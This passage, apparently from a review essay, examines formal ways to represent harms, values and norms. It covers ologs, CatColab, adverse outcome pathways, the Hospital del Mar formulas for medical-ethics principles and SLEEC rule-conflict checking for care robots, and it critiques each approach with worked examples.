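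The ontology is more useful for finding words with several meanings. ArchiMate, a language for modelling organisations, has a single "risk" element, which Sales and colleagues show can mean a chain of events, an asset's overall exposure or an assessment of what to do about a risk. They left further validation with risk experts to future work.

### Translating between two models

Each of these ontologies offers one vocabulary for everyone. The professions could instead keep their own models and translate between them. *Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) proposes a kind of diagram for this, the ontology log or olog, in which an author records their own view of a subject.

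An olog consists of boxes and arrows. Each box contains a phrase such as "a person" and represents a kind of thing. Each arrow represents a function, so it must lead from every instance of the first box to exactly one instance of the second. "A person has as mother a woman" is a valid arrow, but "a father has a child" isn't, because a father may have several children. To express that relationship, the author adds a box for father-child pairs, with one arrow from the pair to the father and one to the child.

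Authors can also declare that two routes through the diagram always lead to the same result. For example, going from a person to their pair of parents and then to the woman in that pair should give the same result as going directly to their mother. If the data give two different women, there is a mistake somewhere. The rules check only this sort of structure. Spivak and Kent treat disputes about content as discrepancies between world-views, so an olog in which only people can suffer harm is as valid as one that includes fungi.

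A translation from one olog to another is a functor, a term from category theory, the branch of mathematics behind ologs. It sends each box to a box and each arrow to an arrow or a chain of arrows. It must also preserve any declared equalities and the way arrows combine:

$$F(f;g)=F(f);F(g)$$

Here f;g means following arrow f and then arrow g. Translating a whole route must give the same result as translating each step and joining the translations.

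Suppose the doctor and the ecologist draw these models:

$$\textbf{Doctor:}\quad\text{a harm}\xrightarrow{\text{happens to}}\text{a person}\xrightarrow{\text{lives in}}\text{a place}$$

$$\textbf{Ecologist:}\quad\text{a harm}\xrightarrow{\text{happens to}}\text{a population}\xrightarrow{\text{lives in}}\text{a place},\qquad\text{an organism}\xrightarrow{\text{belongs to}}\text{a population}$$

To translate the doctor's model into the ecologist's, the team matches harm with harm, place with place, and person with organism. "A person lives in a place" becomes two arrows, "an organism belongs to a population" and "a population lives in a place". But "a harm happens to a person" has no counterpart, because the arrows from "a harm" in the ecologist's model lead only to a population and then to a place, never to an organism. The team can't reverse the arrow from organism to population, because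 an arrow must link each thing to exactly one other, and a population usually has many members.

The translation fails at a single arrow, so the team can see where the models differ. Both models have a route from a harm to a place, so the doctor and the ecologist can combine their records of where harm occurred, but not their records of who or what suffered it.

The ecologist could fix this by adding a box for "a pair (h, o), where h is a harm and o is an organism that h affected". The doctor's "a harm" then translates as one of these pairs, and "happens to" becomes the arrow from the pair to the organism. So a harm in the doctor's sense is one individual's share of a harm in the ecologist's sense. The doctor would count three asthma attacks as three harms, but the ecologist might count them as a single harm to the village's population. In that case, a rule that grounds the drone after two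 harms would ground it under the doctor's model but not under the ecologist's.

Some harms would still have no pair in the doctor's model. If spraying kills the insects that birds eat and the birds raise fewer chicks, the population may shrink even though nobody can point to a bird that suffered. The doctor and the ecologist may disagree about whether this is a harm at all, which is a disagreement about values.

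A successful translation proves less than a failed one, because a translation can satisfy all the rules and still be useless. For example, the team could match every box in the doctor's model to "a population" and every arrow to the route that stays at that box. People have to choose sensible matches for the boxes before they can use the mathematics to test whether the arrows fit.

A more flexible language can also hide the mismatch. *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017) develops a version of ologs based on relations, in which a harm may have many bearers. An arrow from a population to its members is valid in this version, so the doctor's arrow could translate as "a harm happens to every member of a population". One asthma attack would then count as harm to all 200 villagers. The translation would correctly fail only if the doctor had also stated that each attack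 has exactly one bearer.

### Software for building models together

The Topos Institute, a research organisation, develops software based on the same mathematics. John Baez describes two tools for epidemiologists in Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology*. Both use stock-flow diagrams, in which boxes stand for groups of people and arrows show people moving between them. In his example, susceptible people become infective, recover and later become susceptible again. Once the modeller adds formulas for the rates, the diagram determines a set of differential equations. For the infective group, a common choice is

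$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I$$

where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infective people, β sets the rate of infection and γ the rate of recovery.

StockFlow, the first tool, is a library for the programming language Julia. The second, ModelCollab, runs in a web browser and requires no knowledge of Julia or category theory. A team can use it to build a large model together from smaller ones, although new StockFlow features take time to reach it. Baez expects it to be useful when stakeholders help to build a model, but he reports no trial.

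StockFlow can also turn a stock-flow diagram into a causal loop diagram, which shows only what affects what. An epidemiologist could work on the equations while a resident checked the arrows, and both would be using the same model. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) lists such mappings between diagram types as a benefit of category theory for modelling teams.

Patterson (2024) announced CatColab, a newer tool with a wider purpose, as a way to make this kind of modelling accessible to people without training in mathematics. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the goal is that anyone "from citizen to scientist" can contribute in a language they find comfortable, such as ordinary prose, a flowchart or differential equations. Users choose a "logic", a small modelling language for one kind of problem, and build a model in it.

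Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes the June 2026 release, which lets users of any of these logics join models that share a variable. The institute's example uses a simple predator-prey model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. "Prey" in the first copy and "predator" in the second both refer to the rabbit, and CatColab draws a diagram of the connection. Two professions could likewise keep different words for the same thing, but they would first have to discover that they were talking about the same thing.

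The council would also need translations between models in different logics. The institute's overview of CatColab lists tools for this as future features, but the overview may be out of date, because it also lists composition as a future feature and CatColab now has it. In the version that Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes, users could choose a logic but not modify it, so a resident could add a new box to a diagram but not a new kind of box.

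In the talk *Why build a categorical model?*, the mathematician Tim Hosgood (2026) redrew a published model of the immune response as such a diagram, so that others could point to a part and object that it "sounds wrong". In the published equations, infected cells die, and virus and interferon (a signalling protein) appear, all in proportion to the number of infected cells. The equations would be the same whether this was one process or three separate ones. Anyone who draws the diagram has to choose, and an immunologist can then disagree. Hosgood typed the diagram as code, and his list of mistakes includes a box for "inteferon" beside one for "interferon", which a human reader would probably recognise as a typo but a program would treat as two substances.

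### The January 2026 workshop

Hosgood also helped to organise a workshop on formal modelling in global health at the American Institute of Mathematics in Pasadena from 12 to 16 January 2026. Participants included mathematicians, epidemiologists, philosophers and software engineers. The institute's summary, *Formal scientific modeling*, gives a shared conceptual vocabulary as a primary goal. Participants considered whether the obstacles go deeper than terminology because disciplines represent causes, evidence and uncertainty in incompatible ways.

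Three groups modelled an imaginary outbreak in Pasadena. One had to decide how much medicine to order, another whom to vaccinate, and the third how to divide a limited budget among treatment, vaccination and education. According to the summary, the exercise was a highlight because it showed how many difficulties arise in practice and how modellers in different fields need to communicate.

The second and third groups had to "minimize consequences of the outbreak", but their instructions don't define the consequences. Even with the same model of how the disease spreads, a group that counts deaths might vaccinate the elderly first, while a group that counts days of missed school might start with children.

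The workshop produced a list of open problems, draft frameworks for connecting models, plans for software and seven continuing working groups. The groups' topics include models with different time scales and the use of CatColab in education. The summary doesn't present an agreed vocabulary and lists semantics, usability and validation among the unresolved problems. The result is reasonable for five days' work, but the primary goal remains largely unmet.

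### Adverse outcome pathways

Toxicologists already use a structured vocabulary. An adverse outcome pathway describes the steps by which a chemical causes damage, from a first event in a molecule to an effect on a whole organism. For example, an allergen in latex gloves binds to a receptor on an immune cell, which triggers further events that lead to an itchy rash. Each event has its own entry, so a chemist can describe the first step and a dermatologist the last.

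The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) coordinates this work. The shared website, the AOP-Wiki, held more than 400 pathways in 2023, including 256 on the OECD's official workplan, and had over 800 developers and users. Pathways for skin irritation contributed to regulatory changes in Europe, including the retirement of a test that usually involved rubbing chemicals on shaved hamsters or rabbits.

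These figures come from *How to Catalyze a Collaboration*, by Annamaria Carusi, Laure-Alix Clerbaux and Clemens Wittwehr, in Issues in Science and Technology. The article also describes CIAO, a project the three helped to run, in which about 80 researchers from 20 countries used pathways to study COVID-19. One participant said that people sometimes used different names for the same thing, "or the other way around". Placing events in a common diagram helped participants find such misunderstandings, even when it didn't immediately give them shared terms.

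Participants also changed the framework. One group added factors such as age and sex, which affect how a disease develops. Another, which named itself the "rogue" group, wanted to include socioeconomic factors and questioned whether a pathway should always begin with a molecular event. Under that rule, a researcher can't start a pathway with the crowded housing that exposed someone to the virus.

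This is the best evidence here that a structured vocabulary helps different specialists work together, but it comes from surveys and interviews by the project's own organisers. The participants were highly motivated volunteers, many of whom couldn't go to their laboratories, and there was no comparison group working without pathways.

CIAO also had a dispute that no pathway could settle. One participant objected to sharing authorship with someone affiliated with a tobacco company, and people could have disagreed about this even if they all agreed on how smoking damages the lungs. The argument delayed a publication for several months. The organisers responded with written criteria for membership and authorship, and rules for resolving conflicts.

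### Recording what matters, and to whom

The council's advisers could be in the same position. A good model could predict how many species and trees would survive if they left part of the wood unsprayed, but it could not determine whether the extra fungi would be worth the lost trees. The two published ontologies come closer to doing that because they include norms and goals, but users have to supply these themselves.

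There is also little evidence about how people like the villagers would use these tools. CIAO's participants were researchers and other specialists, and the American Institute of Mathematics announced its workshop for research communities. A villager might easily correct a causal loop diagram, or might hesitate to challenge it because it looks scientific.

The team could still record the assessor separately, as Sales and colleagues do, without adopting their theory of value. It would record the loss of fungi once, as an event with a cause and a baseline, and attach each person's judgement to it. The ecologist might call the loss a serious harm while the engineer calls it acceptable. A reasoner would find no contradiction, because each judgement is recorded as one person's view. The team could then search for every event on which the assessors disagree and use the results as the agenda for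 its next meeting. Mushroom-picking families could answer a question in plain language, and the builder could enter their judgements.

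## Writing medical ethics as formulas: the Hospital del Mar study

Software that has to judge new cases by itself needs a way to calculate whether an action serves a value, whereas a meeting's agenda needs only a record that the ecologist calls a loss serious. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a general format for this calculation in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. Computer scientists and doctors in Barcelona then tried to write formulas for the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice.

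### Values as taxonomies

In Osman and d'Inverno's model, a value is a taxonomy, a diagram in which a broad concept branches into more specific ones. The lowest nodes are properties that a computer can check. In the taxonomy for their mutual aid app, "fairness" branches into two communities' meanings of the word, "balanced give and take" for a group of single mothers and "balanced division of labour" for the volunteers who help older people. "Balanced give and take" has two possible properties beneath it. One compares how often a member asks for help with how often she offers it. The other compares how often she asks with how often someone accepts her offer. A member who keeps volunteering but never gets picked would do well on the first property and badly on the second.

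Each node can also have an importance, for example from −1 for a value that people oppose to 1 for one they fully support. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that a concept's importance should be the average of its children's:

$$I(p)=\frac{1}{|X_p|}\sum_{c\in X_p} I(c)$$

Here X is the set of concepts or properties directly below p. Averaging their ratings can lower a value's score even when people care about it as much as before. Suppose "give and take" is the only meaning of fairness in the diagram and the single mothers rate it 0.8, so fairness also gets 0.8. Someone then adds "division of labour" as a second meaning, for the other community, and the mothers rate it 0. Their score for fairness drops to 0.4. Using the highest rating in X instead would avoid this and would still meet the conditions that Osman and d'Inverno set for the calculation.

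It is also easy to write a property backwards. At one point Osman and d'Inverno describe give and take as balanced when the ratio of requests to offers is greater than 1. Taken literally, this picks out people who ask for more than they give. They state it correctly elsewhere, but a computer given this version would have applied it as written.

### The hospital and its treatment scale

Doctors at Hospital del Mar use a scale called NIT to agree with patients, or their representatives, on how intensively to treat them. At level 1, any measure that prolongs life is acceptable. At level 5, the patient is dying and receives only comfort care. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues explain in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* that the hospital developed the scale in 2019–2020 to help with conflicts between patients, families and staff. The researchers want to add software that shows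 a doctor which values each possible action would promote or demote.

In one case from the Hospital del Mar study, a 73-year-old with a complex chronic disease and less than six months to live entered the hospital at level 4, which is for controlling symptoms. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice, which is the kind of judgment the software would have to reproduce.

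The computer scientists and three of the hospital's doctors developed the formulas in long discussions over several months in 2023–2024, which Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*. They began by dividing the principles into two kinds, following the ethicist Robert Veatch. Beneficence and non-maleficence are consequence-based, so only the results for the patient count. Autonomy and justice are duty-based, so an action respects them only if it is morally acceptable, whatever its results.

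This division already involves an ethical choice. Many doctors think of non-maleficence as a duty not to injure patients, but if only results count, a decline caused by a careless doctor scores the same as one caused by the disease.

### Adding up changes in a patient

The three doctors helped to choose variables that describe a patient whatever the diagnosis. The list has thirteen, although two of them share a number: age, complex chronic disease, short-term survival, expected survival, frailty, clinical risk group, social support, independence in basic activities (the Barthel index), independence in complex activities such as shopping (the Lawton index), advance directives, cognitive deterioration, emotional distress and physical discomfort. The general formula compares the values of the relevant variables before and after an action:

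$$f_V=G_V\!\left(\sum_i g^i_V(c_i,c'_i)\right)$$

V is the principle, and c and c′ are a variable's values before and after the action. The function g scores the change in one variable, and G turns the total into a final score. For example, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest that g could be c − c′ and G could leave the total unchanged.

With this choice, a decrease counts as an improvement, which is right for discomfort but wrong for the Barthel index, where higher scores are better. In an example from the *US Behavioral Health Profiles Implementation Guide*, a patient who is independent or continent on all ten items scores a total of 100. The table applies the formula to an invented patient, with each variable's categories numbered from 0.

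| Variable | Before | After | Before minus after | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (2 is high) | 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Frailty (2 is high) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Barthel band (4 is fully independent) | 1 | 3 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | | | 0 | +4 |

The patient is in much less pain and can do far more for himself, but the first total shows no benefit. If only his independence had improved, the formula would have scored his recovery as harm. The programmer recodes the Barthel band by subtracting it from 4, so that it measures dependence and falls from 3 to 1. The Lawton index and social support need reversing in the same way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that someone must design and normalise the ranges, but they don't list which variables to reverse.

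Normalising the ranges affects how much each variable counts. If the programmer entered the Barthel index as a percentage, a change from 40 to 95 would far outweigh the two-point change in discomfort. Dividing each change by the variable's full range gives 1 for discomfort and 0.5 for independence, so the pain relief counts twice as much as the regained independence. A doctor might agree with that weighting, but she should know that the formula applies it. Some variables also overlap, so a treatment that gives a patient several more years could improve both survival variables and be counted twice.

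More seriously, the formula compares the patient's outcome with their earlier state, whereas clinicians usually compare it with what would have happened without the treatment. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, a page from the EU-funded project behind the software, describes NIT as a way to choose treatment at the end of life, when most patients are getting worse. If someone's frailty rises from moderate to high during a treatment that kept them alive, the formula counts the change as a loss. Using a prediction of the patient's state without treatment as the baseline would fix this, but a doctor would have to supply it.

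The formula also needs to distinguish beneficence from non-maleficence. Both use the same variables, and if they also used the same functions, they would always get the same score. The catheter case shows that doctors judge the two differently. The team could count only gains for beneficence and only losses for non-maleficence, but it hasn't chosen these functions or any others.

For these two principles, the discussions produced a general form and a list of variables. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write in their introduction that the discussions produced clear equations, but in the body of the paper they present the variables as potentially relevant and the subtraction as an example. They explain that choosing the real functions was slow and would have reflected the views of only a few doctors. In the longer version of their own paper, Osman and d'Inverno go further and describe all four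 principles as formally defined.

### Autonomy as a weighted sum

For autonomy, the group agreed on three norms:

1. The patient must know the implications of having and not having a treatment, unless they choose not to know.
2. Staff must respect the patient's wishes about treatment.
3. Nobody may coerce or persuade the patient to accept or reject a treatment.

These largely match an existing bioethics manual, with several of its norms merged. The second norm, for example, covers consent, withdrawing consent and following earlier wishes when a patient can no longer express any. The medical team decides whether each norm was satisfied, because software would have to interpret consent forms and conversations to do so. A satisfied norm scores 1 and a broken one scores 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest combining the scores as a weighted sum:

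$$f_{\text{autonomy}}=w_1n_1+w_2n_2+w_3n_3$$

With equal weights of one third, a patient scores two thirds if he knows the implications and gets the treatment he asked for, but asked for it only because his son threatened him. This doesn't fit the team's definition of a duty-based value. For example, they say that ignoring a patient's directives is never acceptable in terms of autonomy, so explaining the implications well shouldn't make up for it.

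The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that duties can give way to one another in particular cases, and the Barcelona team follows him in not ranking the four principles. This supports weighing autonomy against other principles, just as a surgeon may accept a small risk of harm for a nearly certain benefit. But it doesn't show that a coerced patient's autonomy was mostly respected, because a doctor who overrides a patient's wishes for a good reason has still overridden them.

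Multiplying the three scores would be stricter, because a single broken norm would reduce the result to 0. But a doctor who forgot to mention an alternative would then get the same score as one who broke all three norms. The software could show both the sum and the product, or show the sum only when no norm has been broken.

The third norm is also very strict if it forbids persuasion. A doctor who persuades a smoker to accept treatment by explaining the reasons for it would break the norm. But the variable the team defines for this norm covers only coercion or pressure by a third party, which may not include the doctor.

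The other variables differ from the norms more seriously. They record whether the patient understood the staff's instructions and whether someone told the patient about the treatments. None records whether the staff respected the patient's wishes. A patient could understand everything, refuse surgery without any pressure and undergo it anyway, and still score 1 on all three variables. The first norm allows patients to choose not to know, but a patient who did so could lose a point.

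### Why justice had no formula

The group found no norms for justice. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain that the literature treats it as an open-ended topic that covers discrimination, access to resources and sometimes the responsibility of institutions. Justice also concerns people other than the patient. To tell whether a treatment is fair, the software would have to compare it with what similar patients received, but the variables describe only one patient at a time.

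The doctors could still judge what was just in a particular case, as they did with the catheter. Benchmarks for language models rely on the same ability. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) counts a choice as promoting justice if it supports fair distribution of benefits, risks or resources. *MedConstBench* (2026) uses three criteria: just distribution, attention to vulnerable groups and practical constraints, and avoidance of bias. In both, whoever applies the definition has to decide what is fair. *MedConstBench* also averages its scores across the four principles, so an answer that scores zero on justice and full marks on the other three still gets 75% of the maximum.

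The demonstration software has a score for justice anyway. VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI* describes a screen with a bar from −1 to 1 for each of the four principles, and VALAWAI's *C2* lists a component that calculates the justice score but gives no formula for it. The screen is not for clinical use. If it were used in a real hospital, a doctor could not tell from the bars that the justice score had a much weaker basis than the other three.

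### A questionnaire for doctors and nurses

Because the discussions were slow and involved only three doctors, and no patients, the team designed a questionnaire that other hospitals could repeat. Its participants judge individual cases and never have to define a principle. The plan has four steps:

1. Five medical professionals each review 15 real cases. They identify potential conflicts between principles, the actions that cause them and the variables that matter.
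2. The researchers vary those variables to create about 150 realistic cases.
3. Ten doctors and nurses each receive 15 of the new cases, including the diagnosis, and predict how a given action would change the patient's variables.
4. Each participant then receives 45 different cases, with a colleague's predictions but without the diagnosis. For each principle, they choose "promoted", "demoted", "not affected" or "don't know".

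Three people would therefore judge each case, giving 450 judgements per principle. The first step also includes open-ended questions, which the team hopes will reveal norms for justice.

The researchers and their medical collaborators expect the diagnosis to make no difference to these judgements once the variables are known. The questionnaire can't really test this, because the people judging the principles never see the diagnosis. The researchers could test it by showing the diagnosis to half of the respondents.

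A search program would then look for a function that fits the answers. It combines the variables and whole numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and tries to maximise

$$\text{Aff}(f)-\lambda\,\text{Comp}(f)$$

Aff measures how well a function f fits the answers, and Comp counts the arithmetic operations in f. One suggestion for Aff is the average distance between the function's result and the participants' answers, coded as 1 for promoted, 0 for not affected and −1 for demoted. This distance must enter with a minus sign because a smaller distance means a better fit. λ sets the penalty for complexity.

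The choice of λ can determine how much of the patient's condition the formula takes into account. Adding up the changes in all thirteen variables takes 25 operations, so the penalty is 1.25 if λ is 0.05. A function that always answers 0 has no penalty, and its average distance from the participants' answers is at most 1, so it would score better than the thirteen-variable sum even if the sum fitted perfectly. If λ were 0.01, the sum's penalty would be only 0.25, and the sum could score better.

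Fitting by average distance also favours the majority. If two participants think an action promoted autonomy and the third thinks it demoted it, a result of 1 is on average 0.67 away from their answers, while a compromise of one third is 0.89 away. The search would therefore select 1, and the formula would not reflect the third person's objection. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also envisage separate functions for individuals, departments or professions, which could preserve such differences, though ten participants are too few to say much about how nurses and doctors differ.

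The simple arithmetic also makes it harder to count only gains for beneficence. A "maximum" operator would make this easy, but the team leaves adding one for later. The published rules for building functions also include the participant's own answer among the inputs. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, because if the rules are taken literally, the best function would just repeat that answer, with no errors and no operations.

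### The follow-up work

The conclusion of the study design says the team "conducted" a user study, but the rest of the paper describes the study as a plan and gives no results. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, an EU report on the project up to March 2025, mentions initial data collection and focus groups but no findings from the questionnaire. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cited the design.

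*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), which the team presented in May 2025, proposes a way to use such judgements to write hospital protocols. The method would learn from clinicians' answers how far each action is likely to promote each principle in a given patient. An algorithm then removes every action that has an alternative at least as good on all four principles and better on at least one. The user picks from the remaining actions, known as the Pareto front, and nobody has to specify how much of one principle to give up for another.

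With invented scores for a patient who has refused both dialysis and intensive care, it would work like this:

| Action | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Dialysis | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Intensive care | −1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | No, dialysis is better |

Dialysis stays on the list despite the patient's refusal because it has the highest score for beneficence. A separate rule against treating people who have refused would remove it before the comparison began. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe their protocol as aligned with all four principles by construction, but being on the Pareto front only means that no alternative scores at least as well on every principle and better on at least one. Their simplified version also makes the chosen action obligatory for every patient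 in the same recorded state. They include no data and leave tests on the hospital's own protocols for future work.

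## Writing norms as rules that can be checked for conflicts

The Barcelona team's weighted sum could score a coerced patient's autonomy at two thirds of the maximum. A rule allows no partial score, because a robot either obeys it or breaks it. But rules can conflict, especially when a lawyer writes one and a nurse writes another, and people may not notice until both apply at once. Calinescu and colleagues write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms in a small language that lets software check for such conflicts before the robot goes into use.

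### From capabilities to rules

The process starts with what the robot can sense and do. The developers of the ALMI care robot worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose its two uses, cooking and emergency calls. The team then names each capability as an event or a measure. An event happens at a particular moment, such as `HumanOnFloor` or `CallEmergencySupport`. A measure is something the robot can look up when needed, such as `userOccupied`. Some capabilities are needed only because of a norm. For example, a robot could announce dinner without checking whether the user is busy, but it might interrupt something private.

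Next, a group that may include ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users chooses the principles that matter for this robot. They find a proxy for each principle and match that proxy to a capability on the list. Assent, the proxy for autonomy, matches `humanAssents`, which depends on speech recognition. If no capability fits, they can add one.

They then write rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless this condition holds". The part after "unless" is called a defeater. It can give a different response, and if it gives none, the rule simply doesn't apply. Calinescu and colleagues list three rules for ALMI:

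| Rule | Text |
|---|---|
| R1, meals | `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater` |
| R2, smoke | `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes` |
| R3, falls | `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`, with the defeater `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` |

Software checks the rules for faults, and the group fixes them. Engineers then connect each name to the robot's sensors and actions, include examples of obeying and breaking the rules in its training data, and add guardrails that block forbidden actions. Finally, they verify a model of the robot's design against the rules.

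### A smoke alarm after a fall

R2 and R3 are each reasonable, but in some situations the robot can't follow both. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent to a call. R3 then forbids calling until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3.

More generally, let b be the length of the ban, d the time allowed for responding to an alarm, and a the time from the fall to the alarm. The robot cannot obey both rules if

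$$a+d\le b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a\le b-d$$

With the times in the table, b is 4 and d is 2, so the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at two and a half minutes, the rules don't logically conflict, because the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call before the deadline. But it would spend that minute and a half standing in a smoky kitchen, so rules that pass the check can still lead to behaviour that isn't sensible.

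Calinescu and colleagues list the ban as four minutes in their table but as three in their discussion of this conflict. They also say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is not true for either length. A three-minute ban would conflict with the smoke rule only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

The repair cuts the ban to one minute, so a robot can always wait for the ban to end and still answer a later alarm in time. But the shorter ban also applies to falls without a fire. When a user refuses help, the robot is now barred from calling for one minute instead of four, and after that no rule stops it from calling.

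An exception for smoke wouldn't cover a fire that starts after the user falls. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the language so that a robot evaluates a rule's conditions when the rule is triggered. If there is no smoke when the user falls, the ban begins, and smoke a minute later doesn't lift it.

The one-minute ban can still make the robot miss the smoke deadline if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, which gives the robot until minute 2 to call. At minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the user falls, answers the robot and refuses help. The new ban lasts until minute 2.5, so the robot misses the deadline. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but R2 doesn't require it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that gives the smoke alarm priority, which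 would resolve the conflict, but their revised rules don't include it, so a checker that uses only those rules can't take it into account.

### A user who cannot answer

The original R3 also forbade the robot from calling on behalf of an unconscious user. The ban ended after four minutes, but no rule then required the robot to call. Because this fault is not a conflict between rules, the software has to compare R3 with the robot's purpose to detect it.

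The original list of capabilities didn't even allow the team to state that purpose properly. With only `humanAssents`, a user who says "leave me alone" and a user who has passed out are the same case. The repair adds a measure, `userResponsive`, and changes the defeater to this:

`unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`

With the new measure, the team can also write down the purpose, which the language calls a fact:

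`exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents) and (not userResponsive) while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

This describes a timeline in which someone falls, can't respond and gets help in time. The old rule makes this timeline impossible, while the new one requires the robot to call for help. The engineers still have to build the new measure, which is another proxy because it depends on whether the user reacts to a question. A deaf user might not react, so the robot would call for help she could have refused. Someone with a concussion who mutters "I'm fine" would count as responsive and might lie there longer.

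### How the software finds faults

Feng and colleagues developed N-Check, a method for finding faults in a whole set of rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that implements it. The tool uses a satisfiability checker, a program that either finds a case in which every statement in a list is true or proves that none exists. Here, a case is a timeline of events with the values of the measures at each point. For most faults, the tool uses the checker to search for a particular kind of timeline.

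| Fault | Timeline the checker looks for | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A rule always conflicts with others | It triggers the rule and obeys the whole set | None exists |
| A rule is redundant | It breaks this rule but obeys all the others | None exists |
| The set is too restrictive | It obeys every rule and includes something the robot should be able to do | None exists |
| The set is insufficient | It obeys every rule and includes something people want to prevent | One exists |

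To run these searches, the software translates each rule into logic. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a robot that helps people dress. When the user asks, it must open the curtains within 30 minutes unless she is underdressed. In slightly simplified form, this becomes

$$\forall r:\text{Request}\;\bigl(\neg\,\text{underDressed}(r)\Rightarrow\exists o:\text{Opening}\;(t_r\le t_o\le t_r+30)\bigr)$$

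In words: for every request r made when the user isn't underdressed, there is an opening o no more than 30 minutes later.

Suppose two more rules require the robot to give a signal as soon as it gets such a request, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The checker looks for a timeline that obeys these two rules but breaks the 30-minute rule. None exists, so the 30-minute rule is redundant. Neither of the other two rules makes it redundant on its own, so an older tool that compares rules in pairs would miss this. If the limit after the signal were 40 minutes, the 30-minute rule would not be redundant.

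Finding the conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm requires a different search, because R2 and R3 conflict only in some situations. N-Check looks for a history in which the robot hasn't broken any rule, but a new duty arrives that it can't fulfil because another duty blocks it. It misses some conflicts that emerge only through a chain of later duties, so there could still be situational conflicts when it reports none.

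Insufficiency is the hardest fault to rule out because people have to think of each danger first. R1, the meal rule, is an example. If the user is painting at dinner time, the robot issues `RemindLater`, and R1 asks nothing more of it. Someone worried about a forgetful user could enter this concern:

`exists MealTime and userOccupied while not InformUser within 60 minutes`

The checker would find a timeline in which she paints for an hour, the robot never mentions dinner and no rule is broken. In the logic, `RemindLater` is only the name of an event and does not commit the robot to reminding her. The checker looks for that timeline only if someone enters the concern. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's view that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they want agreed criteria for deciding when a set of rules is good enough.

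The software also can't distinguish a danger from a purpose, because both have the same form. In one example, Feng and colleagues treat a request to open the curtains from a user who isn't underdressed as a privacy concern, and find the rules insufficient because they permit it. In a later example, they treat the same fact as a desirable behaviour, and the rules pass because they permit it. The person who enters the fact therefore has to know whether it describes a danger or a purpose.

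The tool shows a timeline if one exists and otherwise highlights the parts of the rules that prevent one. Researchers have also tried using language models to help find faults (*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, 2024) and to explain the older checker's output (*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, 2025).

### Nine case studies and 233 rules

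Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a hospital triage system, a factory robot and a drone that diagnoses and treats tree diseases. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. None of them was an ecologist, although the drone treats trees. They worked in small groups of technical and non-technical people, and each group discussed its rules before the software checked them.

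They produced 233 rules, between 15 and 39 per system, and the software took less than a minute to check each set. It found no rule that always conflicted with others, perhaps because people had already removed such obvious mistakes. It found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 dangers that the rules didn't prevent. The groups dismissed six further warnings as spurious. Some of these decisions took real discussion, such as whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was bad behaviour at all, which nobody could have settled by proof.

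The conflicts show why software helps. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of more than 20 measures, so a lawyer and an engineer could easily read through the rules together without thinking of that combination.

Most repairs made the rules longer. Of 87 changes to rules, 52 were additions, and the groups also defined 15 new events or measures. The group working on a self-driving car that has to make way for emergency vehicles began with 19 rules and added 20. New rules can cause new conflicts, so a team has to run the checker again after making repairs.

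The eight rule writers were all co-authors of the paper, so they weren't independent users, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. There was no control group working without the tool. The results show that the software can find faults that careful people have missed, but not how much it improved the rules.

### How many faults were there?

The reported number of faults varies. The figures above add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and its table of repairs covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version of the tool and reports 40 faults for the same total of 233 rules.

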